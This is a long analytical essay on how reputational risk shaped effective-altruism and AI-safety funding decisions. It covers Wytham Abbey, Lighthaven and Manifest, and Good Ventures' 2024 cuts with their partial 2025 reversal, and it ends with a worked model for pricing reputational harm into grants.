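Habryka was right about the huge loss, although the house stood empty for about a year and a half, not the many years he had thought possible. He had suggested keeping it open while looking for a buyer. In the year to June 2025, when the Abbey hosted nothing, Effective Ventures moved about £280,000 from its central funds to cover the running costs. The project had spent about £964,000 the year before, excluding probable depreciation. Staying open might therefore have cost about £680,000 more a year, or £34,000 for each of 20 events. That is between the prices of the plain venue and the hotel, so the suggestion was not absurd. However, many events have to be booked months ahead, which could have made the house harder to sell, and Daniel had concluded that the events were worth less than they cost to run.

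A supporter whom Open Philanthropy consulted before the closure guessed that continuing to fund the Abbey would have looked unwise in 2026 but wise by the early 2030s, as the community grew and organized more good events. Daniel agreed that the project's staff had done a good job and called the outcome a tragic story.

### Lighthaven and the FTX estate

Lightcone bought Lighthaven, then called the Rose Garden Inn, in late 2022 with a loan of about $20 million from Jaan Tallinn. It rents the site to outside organizers for conferences, workshops and retreats. Lightcone needed paying customers to repay the loan, whereas Wytham Abbey was funded by grants and did not have this need.

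Lightcone has also continued to need donations, but its 2025 request for about $2 million covered all its work, so it does not show whether Lighthaven would make or lose money on its own.

In June 2024 the Guardian reported that FTX's administrators wanted almost $5 million back, alleging that the money had helped pay for the property. Tallinn's loan was about four times as large, so FTX's money could have covered only a small part of the purchase and renovation. The claim was still a serious threat to Lightcone, because it was more than twice what Lightcone later sought from donors for a whole year.

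Like the estate's other claims, this one did not mean that the recipient had done anything wrong. But few newspaper readers know bankruptcy law, and a demand to return a convicted fraudster's money sounds like an accusation.

### The dispute over Manifest

The same Guardian article criticized events at Lighthaven, including Manifest, a conference for people interested in prediction markets, which let traders bet on future events. The Guardian reported that some of the speakers had links to eugenics and scientific racism. In the headline, it combined this with the bankruptcy claim, reporting that Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties and that FTX wanted its money back. The Guardian later corrected parts of the article, but people on both sides of the argument over it accepted that speakers with very controversial views on race had attended.

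Critics of the guest list argued that an invitation gives a speaker status even if the talk is about something harmless. They also thought such speakers drive other people away. A young researcher might reasonably stay home if some guests had called her ancestry inferior, and the organizers would never learn why. If enough people like her stayed away, the next year's audience would be more tolerant of those views without anyone planning it.

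Defenders replied that Manifest was about forecasting and that the organizers had invited people for their work on other subjects. Controversial guests were a minority. Some attendees valued having a place to argue with people they strongly disagreed with, and worried that banning a few speakers would lead to banning many. They also thought it unfair to call a conference racist because of opinions that most of its speakers and guests did not share.

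Both sides could be right about the facts they cited, because an event can be worthwhile for most attendees and still put off people the organizers wanted to attend. Attendance figures don't include the people who stayed away, so they can't be used to tell which effect was larger. MATS's rising application numbers have the same limitation, since they don't include people who never applied.

Manifest was not an AI safety event, which matters more for AI safety projects. A fellowship that held a workshop at Lighthaven the following month had no say over Manifest's speakers. But anyone who searched for the venue's name could now find the article, and a cautious official might decline the fellowship's invitation without checking who had organized Manifest.

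### Comparing the two venues

The venues differed in what people objected to and in how much the owner could have done about it.

| | Wytham Abbey | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Visible luxury | A historic manor house with a price of £15 million | A former inn, which attracted less attention for its appearance |
| Control over guests | The project hosted events that served its own charitable purpose | Outside organizers chose the speakers for events such as Manifest |
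| Source of money | Grants from Open Philanthropy | A loan from Tallinn, rent, donations and, according to the estate, FTX |
| Who bore the harm | Effective altruists in general, and groups that shared the label | Lightcone, and other groups that used the site |

FTX's estate connected FTX money to Lighthaven, not Wytham Abbey, but the public anger in late 2022 was about Wytham Abbey. A large house is easier to photograph and ridicule than the source of a deposit or loan is to explain. So a funder that checked only the source of a venue's money would have missed the larger risk.

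A venue's owner can also control how the building looks more easily than who speaks there. Effective Ventures could have avoided the castle jokes by choosing a plainer building. To avoid criticism over speakers, Lightcone would have had to check the speaker lists for other people's events, and the more bookings it refused, the more its critics could treat the events it allowed as ones it approved of. Even so, Lightcone chose its customers, so people who criticize it for hosting an event are criticizing its own conduct. The spillover begins when people blame the venue's other customers for that event.

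At both venues, some of the groups harmed had no vote in the decision. Effective Ventures lost £9 million of its donors' money on Wytham Abbey. Lightcone bore more of the consequences of its own choices, and it also lost Good Ventures' support.

### Why rented venues drew little criticism

An organizer who had held events at Wytham Abbey noticed that groups attracted almost no bad publicity when they rented venues, even if these cost more per day or per person. The Centre for Effective Altruism's large conferences are an example. Effective Ventures counted 5,484 attendees at EA Global in the year to June 2023, and reported that the cost of the Centre's conferences then fell from about $900 per attendee to about $600. At $900 each, that year of EA Global would have cost about $4.9 million, more than Wytham Abbey did that year, even with the forgone return included.

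Part of the reason is that rent is hard to see because it is spread across many invoices, while buying a house produces one large number that fits in a headline. Most readers also don't subtract a building's possible resale value. They compared £15 million with the good that sum could do, although Open Philanthropy had expected the net cost to be much lower.

People also judge a group more by a venue it owns than by one it rents. Guests at a luxurious hotel didn't choose the decor, and they leave after a few days. Buyers of a manor house seem to want to live like its former owners, even if they fill it with researchers who share bathrooms. Many visitors to the Abbey already worked in the movement, so the purchase looked like charity money spent on the charity's friends.

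The Abbey's cost was also a sound reason to judge it more harshly. Each event cost about £86,000, or about £2,900 for each of 30 guests, which is several times the cost of a place at EA Global. The Abbey's events were longer and included beds, but the gap is still large. Renting a venue would also have let Effective Ventures stop paying when money became scarce. Instead, it needed a year and a half to find a buyer and lost most of the purchase price. The final cost was therefore closer to the full £15 million that some people had assumed than to the funder's estimate of a few million dollars.

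## How Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and other funders changed what they fund

The Wytham Abbey decision concerned a single grant, but in June 2024, soon after the house hosted its last event, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, some of them close to AI safety. Critics thought Dustin Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He agreed that reputation was part of it, but he gave other reasons and objected when readers reduced them all to public relations.

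### How a grant reaches the donor

Open Philanthropy chose grants, and Good Ventures paid for them with its own money. An investigator made the case for a grant, colleagues reviewed it, and Open Philanthropy recommended it to Good Ventures. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Cari Tuna. She and Dustin Moskovitz later left more decisions to the staff, and according to Lightcone's Oliver Habryka, Good Ventures almost never turned down a recommendation.

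By early 2024 the couple had become more involved again. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that the couple's views would now be reflected in some decisions that his staff would until recently have made alone. Good Ventures still distributes its grants in partnership with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*.

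Concern about reputation can stop a project at several points.

- The investigator can count possible harm to reputation as a cost and weigh it against the good the grant would do, as Max Daniel did when he evaluated Wytham Abbey.
- The donor can refuse the grant, or rule out a whole category in advance, no matter how much good the staff expect.
- Staff who expect a refusal can decide not to recommend the grant.
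- People who hear that a funder avoids projects like theirs can decide not to apply.

A funder's list of refused grants would leave out projects that its staff never put forward and projects that never applied. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much a funder's caution harms the field, and the funder may not know either.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It also no longer planned to enter new causes by default. It said that each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and that it had expanded too fast to allow for this. It apologized to the grantees who would lose funding and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

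Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, which would put the cuts at less than $30 million a year. A group that specialized in one of the abandoned areas could still lose most of its income.

The announcement did not list the areas, so readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pieced together a list. It included work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Berger said that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund the area.

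One commenter compared the cuts to a mass layoff. When a company dismisses many people in the same town and trade, each has a harder time finding work, and the commenter thought grantees in a small field were in the same position. A large funder that leaves such a field for reasons unrelated to the grantees' work should therefore leave slowly.

For AI safety groups, the most important exclusion was the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve human reasoning. Many of them have long worried about AI. Good Ventures still prioritized AI safety, and Lightcone ran a forum and a venue that AI safety researchers used, but Habryka said Lightcone could no longer get a grant. He called the new policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions.

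Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to make narrower cuts, but he couldn't predict from his impressions when making a grant whether he would later regret it, so he had resorted to "broad strokes". Habryka found this a reasonable description but thought Berger's post should have made it clearer. He was right, because a group that read only the announcement would have concluded that its funding was safe as long as its cause was still being funded.

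Lightcone's difficulties with Open Philanthropy had begun earlier. About 14 months before the announcement, Habryka asked it to fund the development of Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to let donors other than Jaan Tallinn distribute money to important causes. By his account, Open Philanthropy's staff told him after six months of delays that they would fund only LessWrong. He conceded that it was not crazy for them to think Tallinn was better placed to pay for the rest. If that was their reason, they declined to fund the rest because another donor was available, not because of Lightcone's reputation.

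### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length under Berger's post, which drew 143 comments. He has since deleted his account, so the forum lists his comments as anonymous.

Moskovitz wrote that every cause he funded took some of his energy, which was harder to give when he lacked conviction. He was anxious about retribution for his political work that year, but he believed in the work and accepted the stress. He was less sure that money spent on insects did more good than money spent on chickens, cows or pigs. Long thought hadn't persuaded him, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. When money had seemed almost unlimited, he and his colleagues had assumed that their attention and energy were too.

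Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported, and did not want to find out again that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He partly blamed "decoupling", the rationalist habit of judging what people say on one subject regardless of their opinions on other subjects, because he thought it made room for people with fringe views. The Guardian's article about speakers at Manifest appeared the same month. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm.

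He also worried that research on digital minds would encourage the public to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. Groups that had never studied digital minds would then have to correct that impression. He later added that he took the moral question seriously and hoped another donor would pay for the research and help explain it to the public.

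Much of the confusion about Moskovitz's motives came from one short reply. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might burden them more. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, although he thought the burden also fell on the movement. Many readers concluded that the cuts were about public relations.

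Moskovitz then withdrew his agreement because readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. He had wanted to endorse the second half of Habryka's sentence, which he took to cover downsides other than damage to reputation. One commenter told him it was understandable that readers had noticed the first half. Habryka said that he had not meant only public relations either.

Even without the withdrawn reply, there is good evidence that reputation was one of the reasons. Moskovitz wrote that he could not separate himself from responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise", and that he had cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. Whether reputation was the main reason is much less clear. One reader of the dispute, who admitted knowing little about its background, thought Moskovitz had a moral objection to views that some rationalists tolerated,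 and that critics had recast this as vanity.

Anonymous grants from Good Ventures would have addressed only some of Moskovitz's concerns. Complete secrecy would have prevented bad publicity, but he would still have been paying for a platform he objected to, and he would still have had to decide whether the work was worthwhile. If a journalist had found out about the grants, the secrecy would have made matters worse.

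Moskovitz once proposed giving money to a regranter, an independent organization that would choose the recipients, so that he could tell critics the decisions were not his. His team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but a group that received a grant in 2019 for unrelated work had later supported Boudin. A public clarification had helped only a little.

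The presence of a second large donor had not protected Moskovitz either. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Sam Bankman-Fried's worldview, although the FTX foundation had been entirely separate from his own. In both cases, an association he could not control harmed him. This spillover helps explain why he did not simply trust Open Philanthropy to make the riskier grants on its own.

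### Whether the cuts reduced the risk

Good Ventures could reduce its own reputational risk by leaving an area, but other groups still faced that risk if the work continued. One commenter noted that journalists still called Lighthaven an effective altruism venue after it had lost Open Philanthropy's support. The commenter also expected that new donors might care less than Moskovitz about the movement's public image. If so, the projects he dropped could become more reckless, and outsiders would still associate them with everyone else in effective altruism.

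Another commenter observed that most of the previous year's hostile coverage had concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and the risk of human extinction from AI. Good Ventures was not leaving AI safety, and the areas it dropped had drawn little press attention, apart perhaps from Wytham Abbey. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of criticism would remain, but thought it was still worth reducing. His answer is sound only if the dropped areas would have caused trouble later. That is possible, since an area can be risky before it attracts bad press, but he did not estimate how likely it was.

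Habryka argued that the cuts would also cost the field money. He thought unusual projects, including LessWrong and research into humanity's long-run future, had helped persuade Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb to give, and Good Ventures was withdrawing from that work. Moskovitz thought these donors would probably have given even without Open Philanthropy's earlier support. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as his own giving spread into more unusual areas, and he believed a different approach could have brought in many more donors.

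Neither man had a good way to prove his point. Habryka could only name donors whom the unusual projects had not put off, so his examples can't show how many other people were put off. Moskovitz could not identify the people who might have donated but never did. Asking Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb what first interested them would settle part of the disagreement, and asking wealthy people who had considered funding AI safety but declined would settle more.

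Habryka also thought Moskovitz worried too much about having to defend each grant. He wrote that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, so they should be able to fund good projects the same way. But critics in San Francisco had held Moskovitz responsible for a grantee's politics, and people don't usually hold a yacht owner responsible for the politics of the shipbuilder.

Another critic did not mind Open Philanthropy avoiding controversy, as long as it gained influence by doing so. But in this commenter's experience, Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation among many policy specialists and journalists anyway, partly because of smears and partly because people found it evasive about how far one billionaire's preferences limited its choices. Caution can damage a funder's reputation if people think the funder is hiding its reasons.

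### The claim that projects had to be obviously safe

Habryka gave a fuller account of his criticism in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He believed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, he said, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

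The distinction matters most to small projects. Suppose an investigator wants to give $200,000 to a forum that once hosted an ugly argument about race. She is the only person who has studied the risk of further trouble, and she thinks it is slight, but explaining why to Moskovitz would take an hour of his time. That might be worthwhile for a $20 million grant. For $200,000, she will probably choose a project that needs no explanation instead.

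Statements from the funders support some of this. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's description of the staff, that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

Only Habryka's word supports his further claim that staff passed over good projects because they could not get them considered. He had lost funding himself, and the hosts of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

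In an earlier comment, which he labeled as partly speculative, Habryka had made the broader charge that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work even slightly right of center, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want the association. Another commenter cited counterexamples, including a 2021 grant to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. That grant came before the change Habryka described, so it shows only that Open Philanthropy had not always avoided funding conservatives.

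Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser answered several such criticisms in November 2024. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that he kept hearing misconceptions about which AI projects Open Philanthropy funded and why. He said that most guesses he had heard about its reasons for refusing a grant were wrong, and that his team regularly recommended work with conservative audiences to "several funders".

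A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures as one of them. He then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy, might change, and were far narrower than Habryka had claimed. He also thought they should not affect people's plans much, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for this work. He lacked good projects to fund. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could run them.

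Open Philanthropy acknowledged an exclusion, and the dispute is about how wide it was. An unclear limit can deter more people than the donor intends. For example, the founder of a policy group may avoid conservative work entirely if she can't tell how much of it would endanger her main grant.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

Good Ventures loosened the policy after about 15 months. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now open to its recommendations on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community in the update. It did not consider the update a large change in practice, because it was already working with more donors besides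 Good Ventures.

The reversal makes it less likely that Good Ventures had simply judged research on digital minds worthless, and Moskovitz had denied from the start that it had. Open Philanthropy did not explain what had changed. Possible reasons include greater public interest in the subject, donors having more time, and donors worrying less about how the funding looked.

### How other funders handle the same risk

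Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 donors other than Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money to organizations in the field, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. But these donors turned down most of its recommendations, and he described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders it advised.

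The Navigation Fund committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other work on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding.

One LTFF manager described pressure from the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, rather than from a donor. A legally separate fund with a less familiar name would have had more freedom.

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious alternative for a project that Good Ventures won't support, but it too can reject people for what they say in public. It dropped one researcher's grant in October 2026 for a reason closer to Moskovitz's objection to paying for certain platforms than to a forecast of bad publicity. Moskovitz became the fund's second donor in 2026, which could make it more cautious if its grant recommenders begin to favor projects that both donors will accept. It could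 also have the opposite effect if Tallinn pays for whatever Moskovitz declines.

One of the people behind Manifund suspects that this caution has affected it. This person wrote that Manifund, the Manifest conference and the prediction market company Manifold had never received money from Open Philanthropy. The writer thought they had at first been too hard to evaluate, and that Manifest's choice of speakers may later have made them look like a reputational risk. The writer called this speculation, and Open Philanthropy's general warning about outsiders' guesses applies to it.

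Longview advises multiple donors, so it presumably has to work around their preferences, as Open Philanthropy does. It is unclear how much weight Longview gives to reputation itself.

| Funder | How reputation or values affected known decisions | Cost or veto |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Daniel weighed publicity against other considerations at Wytham Abbey, and staff also had to work within donors' limits | Cost, subject to donors' vetoes |
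| Good Ventures | It ruled out some causes and associations, then reopened a few case by case | Veto |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Its host's concerns narrowed what one manager would consider | Informal limit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | It withdrew a recommendation because of a researcher's public statements | Veto, based on values |
| Manifund | No known refusal on these grounds | Unclear |
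| Longview | No known refusal on these grounds | Unclear |

Open Philanthropy comes closest to treating reputational harm as something that enough expected good could outweigh. When a funder vetoes a project over reputation, the project's quality makes no difference. But a veto is much quicker to apply, which matters to a donor who is short of time and can't predict which grants he will regret.

Applicants could plan around either approach if funders described it clearly. One commenter noted that a person who thinks conservative outreach on AI is important might earn money to donate, instead of starting an organization, if they learned that the largest funder would not fund such work. Moskovitz, however, preferred to give fewer details because he had found that every explanation he gave the community gave people more to argue about.

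## Putting a number on reputational risk in a grant estimate

A funder that treats reputational harm as a cost, instead of vetoing whatever looks risky, needs some idea of how large the cost is. A simple estimate is:

net value = benefit − cost − p × L

Here p is the increase in the chance of a scandal that the grant itself causes, and L is the loss if the scandal happens:

L = share of value lost × yearly value of the exposed projects × years

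The exposed projects are all those that people would treat worse after the scandal, including many that had no part in it.

All the amounts have to be in the same unit. A convenient one is the good done by a dollar spent on a project that only just meets the funding bar. A grant with a benefit of $1.3 million then does as much good as $1.3 million spent on such projects.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A funder is considering a $1 million grant to a fellowship. The grant has an expected benefit of $1.3 million and would raise the chance of a scandal by 2 percentage points. A scandal would reduce the value of projects worth $100 million a year by 1 percent for two years.

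L is therefore $2 million, and the expected harm is 2 percent of that, or $40,000. This reduces the grant's net value from $300,000 to $260,000, so the funder should still make it. The grant would break even only if p were 15 percent, because 15 percent of $2 million is $300,000.

The result changes if the grant also carries a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose the grant creates a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out all the exposed work for two years, a loss of $200 million. That adds $200,000 to the expected harm.

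| Invented example | Expected harm | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of an ordinary scandal | $40,000 | $260,000 |
| 15% chance of an ordinary scandal | $300,000 | $0 |
| 2% chance of an ordinary scandal and 0.1% chance of a disaster | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| 2% chance of an ordinary scandal and 0.2% chance of a disaster | $440,000 | −$140,000 |

The disaster in the third row is one-twentieth as likely as the ordinary scandal, but it accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm. The decision now depends on whether the chance of disaster is closer to 0.1 or 0.2 percent, which nobody can determine from a fellowship's application.

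The estimate also has to cover grants that link projects without making a scandal more likely. Suppose a fiscal sponsor has a 5 percent chance of a scandal whatever the funder does, and a grant moves projects worth another $50 million a year into the sponsor's legal entity, raising L from $2 million to $3 million. The grant adds $50,000 of expected harm even though p, the chance of a scandal that it adds, is zero. A careful funder would therefore multiply the total chance of a scandal by L for the whole group, and compare the results with and without the grant.

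### Earlier attempts to measure the risk

Foundations rarely publish estimates like this. *Foundations Don't Know What They're Risking* (Winkelstein and Whelpton, 2017) describes a scan of 15 years of American writing about risk in philanthropy. The scan found 72 reports, case studies, blog posts and conference papers, but quantitative evaluations of risk were "missing entirely", apart from a survey by Winkelstein's organization. A brief search found no published estimate of reputational risk for an AI safety grant.

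The nearest equivalent is a model of how scandals affect a growing community. In *Are there diseconomies of scale in the reputation of communities?*, Ben and Lizka assume that each scandal multiplies every member's effectiveness by the same factor, K, between 0 and 1. If K is 0.95, one scandal in a year reduces the group's impact by 5 percent, and two reduce it by 9.75 percent. A larger group achieves more but also contains more people who might cause a scandal.

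In Ben and Lizka's model, growth always helps if scandals increase no faster than the logarithm of the group's size. This also requires each scandal to be fairly mild, but at a 5 percent loss per scandal, the result would fail only if every doubling of the group brought more than 13 extra scandals a year. If scandals increase faster than the logarithm, there is a size beyond which new members do more harm than good. Ben and Lizka thought effective altruism was unlikely to have reached its best size. But their answer changed greatly with the inputs, and they thought the model was quite likely flawed.

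Their figures can be put into the grant formula. Ben thought FTX was probably among the few scandals that had made people in the movement more than 5 percent less effective. He estimated that the movement had accumulated 10,000 to 20,000 person-years by then, which suggests one such scandal per 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. In a community of 10,000 people, a 5 percent loss for one year is 500 person-years. Each additional member therefore adds an expected annual loss of 0.025 to 0.05 person-years, or 2.5 to 5 percent of what an average member contributes.

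A reader made an objection that would raise this estimate of the harm. He thought ten times the resources would produce only about three times the impact, because people take the best opportunities first. If so, a new member contributes slightly less than half the average, while a scandal still damages everyone's work. The expected harm is then roughly 5 to 10 percent of the new member's contribution. Likewise, a grant to a project that barely qualifies for funding can endanger much better projects.

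Researchers have measured reputational losses more precisely for companies. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misleading investors about their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The paper estimated that the reputational penalty, defined as the loss from lower sales and higher costs of borrowing and contracting, was more than 7.5 times as large. This loss fell on the offenders themselves, so it can't be used to estimate the harm to innocent organizations.

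### Where the inputs could come from

How much a grant raises the chance of a scandal is mostly a guess. At Ben and Lizka's base rate, a grant that pays ten people for a year would add 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points to the chance of another scandal on the scale of FTX, if those people would otherwise have worked elsewhere. But that rate is based on a single event, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one-fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate. Bankman-Fried was a donor, so his case is probably a better guide to the risk of accepting donations than to the risk of making grants.

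There is no base rate for smaller scandals, but a large funder could produce one by counting how many of its last 500 grants led to bad publicity that a partner, applicant or donor later mentioned as a concern. Some applicants it turned down will have gone ahead with other money, and comparing them with the funded projects would help the funder estimate how much of the risk came from its support.

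Investigators would then have to adjust the rate for the specific project. Ben and Lizka list features of effective altruism that probably make scandals more frequent, including its many young members, the overlap between colleagues and friends, and how much discussion stays public indefinitely. A residential program for students has more of these features than a grant for an experienced researcher's computing costs. Investigators can use the list to help rank the two grants by risk, but not to estimate whether the first is twice or twenty times as risky.

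Warning signs about a particular person are even harder to turn into a probability. *How could we have avoided this*, written after FTX fell, recalls that about half of the staff at Bankman-Fried's trading firm had left at one time, and that someone had noted the possible reputational risk six months earlier. Such signs are easy to find afterwards, and many honest organizations also lose half their staff. To learn how well these signs predict trouble, a funder would have to record them for all its grantees before it knew which grantees would cause trouble.

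Evidence about the share of value lost comes mostly from the studies of chemical accidents and retracted papers, where innocent companies lost up to about 1 percent and related articles about 6 percent. A loss of 1 percent is therefore plausible for AI safety projects, but the figure comes from other fields. *Putting things in perspective*, a post about the FTX crisis, argues that much more of the community's value lies in its institutions and social network than in its brand, which is a reason to expect a low figure. The institutions and network can survive a year of bad press if the people in them still trust one another.

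Surveys and applicant numbers could eventually provide a better figure, but counting departures can mislead in either direction. Ben and Lizka note that the most committed members may achieve the most and care least about a scandal, in which case the count would overstate the loss. The loss would be larger than the count implies if prominent members, who may be the most productive, suffer the most damage.

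The yearly value of the exposed projects is the easiest input to estimate, because the largest funders publish many of their grants. The funder still has to decide how exposed each project is. For example, it might count all $60 million of projects that share a label with the grantee, and a guessed 20 percent of the $200 million of projects that share only a funder. That gives the $100 million in the worked example.

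The value exposed has also grown quickly. If a scandal exposed $1 billion of work a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to fund in 2026, L would be $20 million and the expected harm at p = 2 percent would be $400,000. The same fellowship would no longer deserve its grant, simply because the field had grown. That probably overstates the change. Ben and Lizka suspect that a scandal does less harm to each member of a larger group, because people are slower to blame everyone in it and more likely to have a settled opinion of it already. A funder that raises its estimate of the value exposed should therefore lower its estimate of the share lost.

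One reader pointed out that Ben and Lizka left out how long the harm lasts. The two-year figure is roughly how long effective altruism's numbers fell after FTX. The harm presumably fades gradually, but a loss that starts at 1 percent and halves every year adds up to the same total as a 1 percent loss lasting two years, which is 2 percent of one year's value. If the full 1 percent loss lasted for ten years, L would be $10 million and the grant would break even at p = 3 percent.

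The $200 million estimate for a disaster is the least well supported number in the example. If FTX reduced the value of exposed projects' reputations by 5 to 10 percent for two years, a repeat would cause a loss of $10 million to $20 million across projects worth $100 million a year. A 0.1 percent chance of that adds only $10,000 to $20,000 to the expected harm. To use the larger figure, a funder should have a specific account of how this project could wipe out the value of all the projects around it, for example by causing deaths or turning governments against the whole field.

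### Mistakes that distort the estimate

An estimate of L based on FTX can easily include the funding shock as well. If a funder already expects projects to lose income when a donor fails, it should leave that income out of the reputational loss. For example, in the fraud study, Karpoff and colleagues found that for each dollar by which a company had falsely inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the misconduct came out. The first dollar had never been real, much like the fortune behind the Future Fund's promises, so only the additional loss can include damage to the company's reputation.

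Funders can make the opposite mistake by considering only themselves. Winkelstein and Whelpton define reputational risk as events that could embarrass a foundation or threaten its brand, which leaves out harm to everyone else. If the funder in the example supports $20 million of the $100 million of exposed work and ignores the rest, it will calculate L as $400,000 and the expected harm as $8,000. It will then think the grant worthwhile until p reaches 75 percent. Alexander Berger regretted this kind of omission in the case of Wytham Abbey.

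Harm to people outside the movement also counts, but it belongs in a separate term because it is not reputational. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* argues that FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruism's institutions, which may therefore have helped cause about $8 billion of damage. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a fraud that size would have an expected harm of $8,000. At one in 100,000, it would be $80,000, twice the ordinary reputational harm in the worked example. No one can estimate such small chances reliably, but a funder that leaves them out is treating them as zero.

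Much criticism of AI safety projects would come whether or not a particular grant went ahead. If a forum has a 5 percent chance of a scandal without new money and a 7 percent chance with it, p is the difference, 2 percentage points. Using 7 percent instead would raise the estimate of expected harm from $40,000 to $140,000. If a grant has already attracted bad publicity, only further harm should count against renewing it.

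Risks that share a cause are harder to combine, because the total expected harm doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. Suppose a funder makes 50 grants like the one in the example. Their total expected harm is $2 million whether or not the risks are connected. If the risks are independent, there is about a 74 percent chance of at most one scandal, and five or more would be very unlikely. If a single cause, such as a shared donor's dishonesty, would set off all 50 scandals, there is a 98 percent chance that nothing happens and a 2 percent chance of losing $100 million. *How could we have avoided this* argues that before FTX fell, people knew that Bankman-Fried held a very large share of the movement's wealth, so they should have known that his fall would be a catastrophe.

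The average loss may also change when scandals happen together. Ben and Lizka suggest that a group that has already had three scandals might be much more vulnerable to a fourth. On the other hand, 50 projects might share a sponsor with a 2 percent chance of one scandal. If an investigator counts that full risk against every grant, she counts the same scandal 50 times.

An estimate that includes only bad publicity will be biased against public work. A useful fellowship can make officials more willing to meet its graduates and similar groups. If the grant in the example had a 10 percent chance of raising the value of the exposed projects by 0.5 percent for two years, the expected gain would be $100,000, more than the expected harm from an ordinary scandal. A bad reputation also doesn't always do much harm. Ben, who used to work in animal rights activism, observed that animal advocates often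 have a terrible public image but seem to be making a lot of progress.

### Prices, vetoes, caps and conditions

A funder can do more about a risk than subtract it from the benefit. The Charity Commission's *Charities and risk management (CC26)* (2010) lists four basic strategies: avoid the activity, reduce the risk, transfer the financial consequences to someone else, or accept the risk. It includes poor public perception among the risks charities face. Transferring the risk is of little use for spillover, because insurance could pay a grantee's legal bills after a scandal but could not restore an official's trust in projects associated with the grantee.

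EA Funds distinguishes grants that may achieve nothing from grants that may do significant harm. Its managers aim to avoid the harmful kind, which comes close to a veto, so the risk ratings it publishes for donors cover only the chance that grants achieve nothing. In principle, a donor who chooses a high-risk fund accepts more failed grants without accepting more harm.

In the worked example, a veto would give up a $300,000 surplus to avoid $40,000 of expected harm. But some decisions should not depend on a calculation. A funder should refuse to support fraud even if it seems useful and unlikely to be discovered, partly because fraud is wrong and partly because people who want the money will be tempted to underestimate the risk. It is also not worth spending several days estimating p and L for a $20,000 grant with no obvious problem. The Charity Commission's *Chapter 2, Tool 1: The risk assessment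 cycle* accepts that charities may reasonably leave out risks that are low in both likelihood and impact.

A funder can also cap its total risk instead of judging each grant separately. It might allow $400,000 of expected reputational harm a year, which would cover ten grants like the one in the example if the estimate leaves out the disaster, but only one if the estimate includes it. The funder would then choose the grants with the largest surplus per dollar of expected harm. Another kind of cap could limit the exposed work that depends on any one legal entity or donor to a fifth of the total. This would deal with shared causes, which are easy to miss when an investigator looks at one grant at a time. But a funder near its limit might have to refuse an excellent project because of grants it made earlier in the year. No AI safety funder is known to publish such a cap.

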